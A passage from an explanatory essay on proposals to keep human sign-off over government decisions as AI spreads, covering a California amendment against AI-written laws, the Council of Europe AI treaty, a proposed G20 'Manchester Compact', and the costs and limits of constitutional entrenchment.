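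Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California State Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would invalidate a law if AI had replaced human judgment in making it. Legislators could still use AI for research. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write the state's laws* (2026) reports that the amendment would need approval from two-thirds of each chamber and then from voters.

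Krell did not explain how anyone would establish that. A legislator who votes for a bill written entirely by software has still voted for it, much as legislators already vote for bills drafted by lobbyists. The amendment could also give opponents of any law a new reason to challenge it in court. A rule that a named person must sign is narrower, but a judge can quickly check whether it was followed.

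Forethought suggests drafting new constitutions in advance, in case disruption from AI briefly makes it possible to adopt one. It also notes that constitutional changes are hard, and would prefer to solve as many of the problems as possible without them.

### International pledges

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must provide effective procedural safeguards where an AI system significantly affects someone's human rights. The explanation published with the treaty mentions human review, but its articles don't require a person to approve each decision. The treaty exempts national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

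On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The compact would have four parts, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026): people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check how developers manage those risks; and AI should be a force for good. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting this agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law at home.

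The compact mainly aims to prevent people from losing control of AI, and it could be valuable for that. Like the nuclear clause in Senator Slotkin's bill, it would do much less to limit the people who keep control. Several G20 governments would be unlikely to accept a rule requiring them to get approval from someone they cannot dismiss.

### The costs of entrenchment

Thomas Jefferson objected to permanent constitutions because he thought the dead should not rule the living. In 1789 he calculated from tables of life expectancy that a constitution should expire after 19 years, which is coincidentally the typical lifespan of constitutions that Elkins and colleagues found. His objection has less force against a sign-off role than against an entrenched policy. For example, a guarantee of jury trial leaves each new majority free to rewrite the criminal law, but not to imprison people whom no jury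 will convict.

Entrenchment could also preserve worse decisions. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding dangerous water pipes and returned to human judgment, which found far fewer. If officials got 10% of a million benefit claims wrong each year and software would get 2% wrong, a constitutional ban on the software would cause 80,000 extra mistakes a year. A later parliament could not easily repeal the ban.

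Protecting a rule from repeal has fewer drawbacks if the rule is narrow and works in one direction. A constitution could require a person's approval before the state imprisons, deports or kills someone, while letting machines grant benefits or order a prisoner's release. Some guilty people would go free because a human refused to act on a correct recommendation, as already happens with juries.

Automation can become hard to reverse too. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) warns of this danger when courts adopt AI. Once an agency has dismissed its officials and lost their expertise, a later government may find it very hard to restore human decisions, even without a constitutional barrier.

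Even an unamendable clause depends on judges who will apply it. Honduras's constitution limited presidents to one term and forbade any amendment of that limit. In 2012 its Congress dismissed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. In 2015 the chamber set the limit aside without an amendment. Juan Orlando Hernández, who had led Congress at the time of the dismissals and was president by the time of the ruling, won a second term in 2017.
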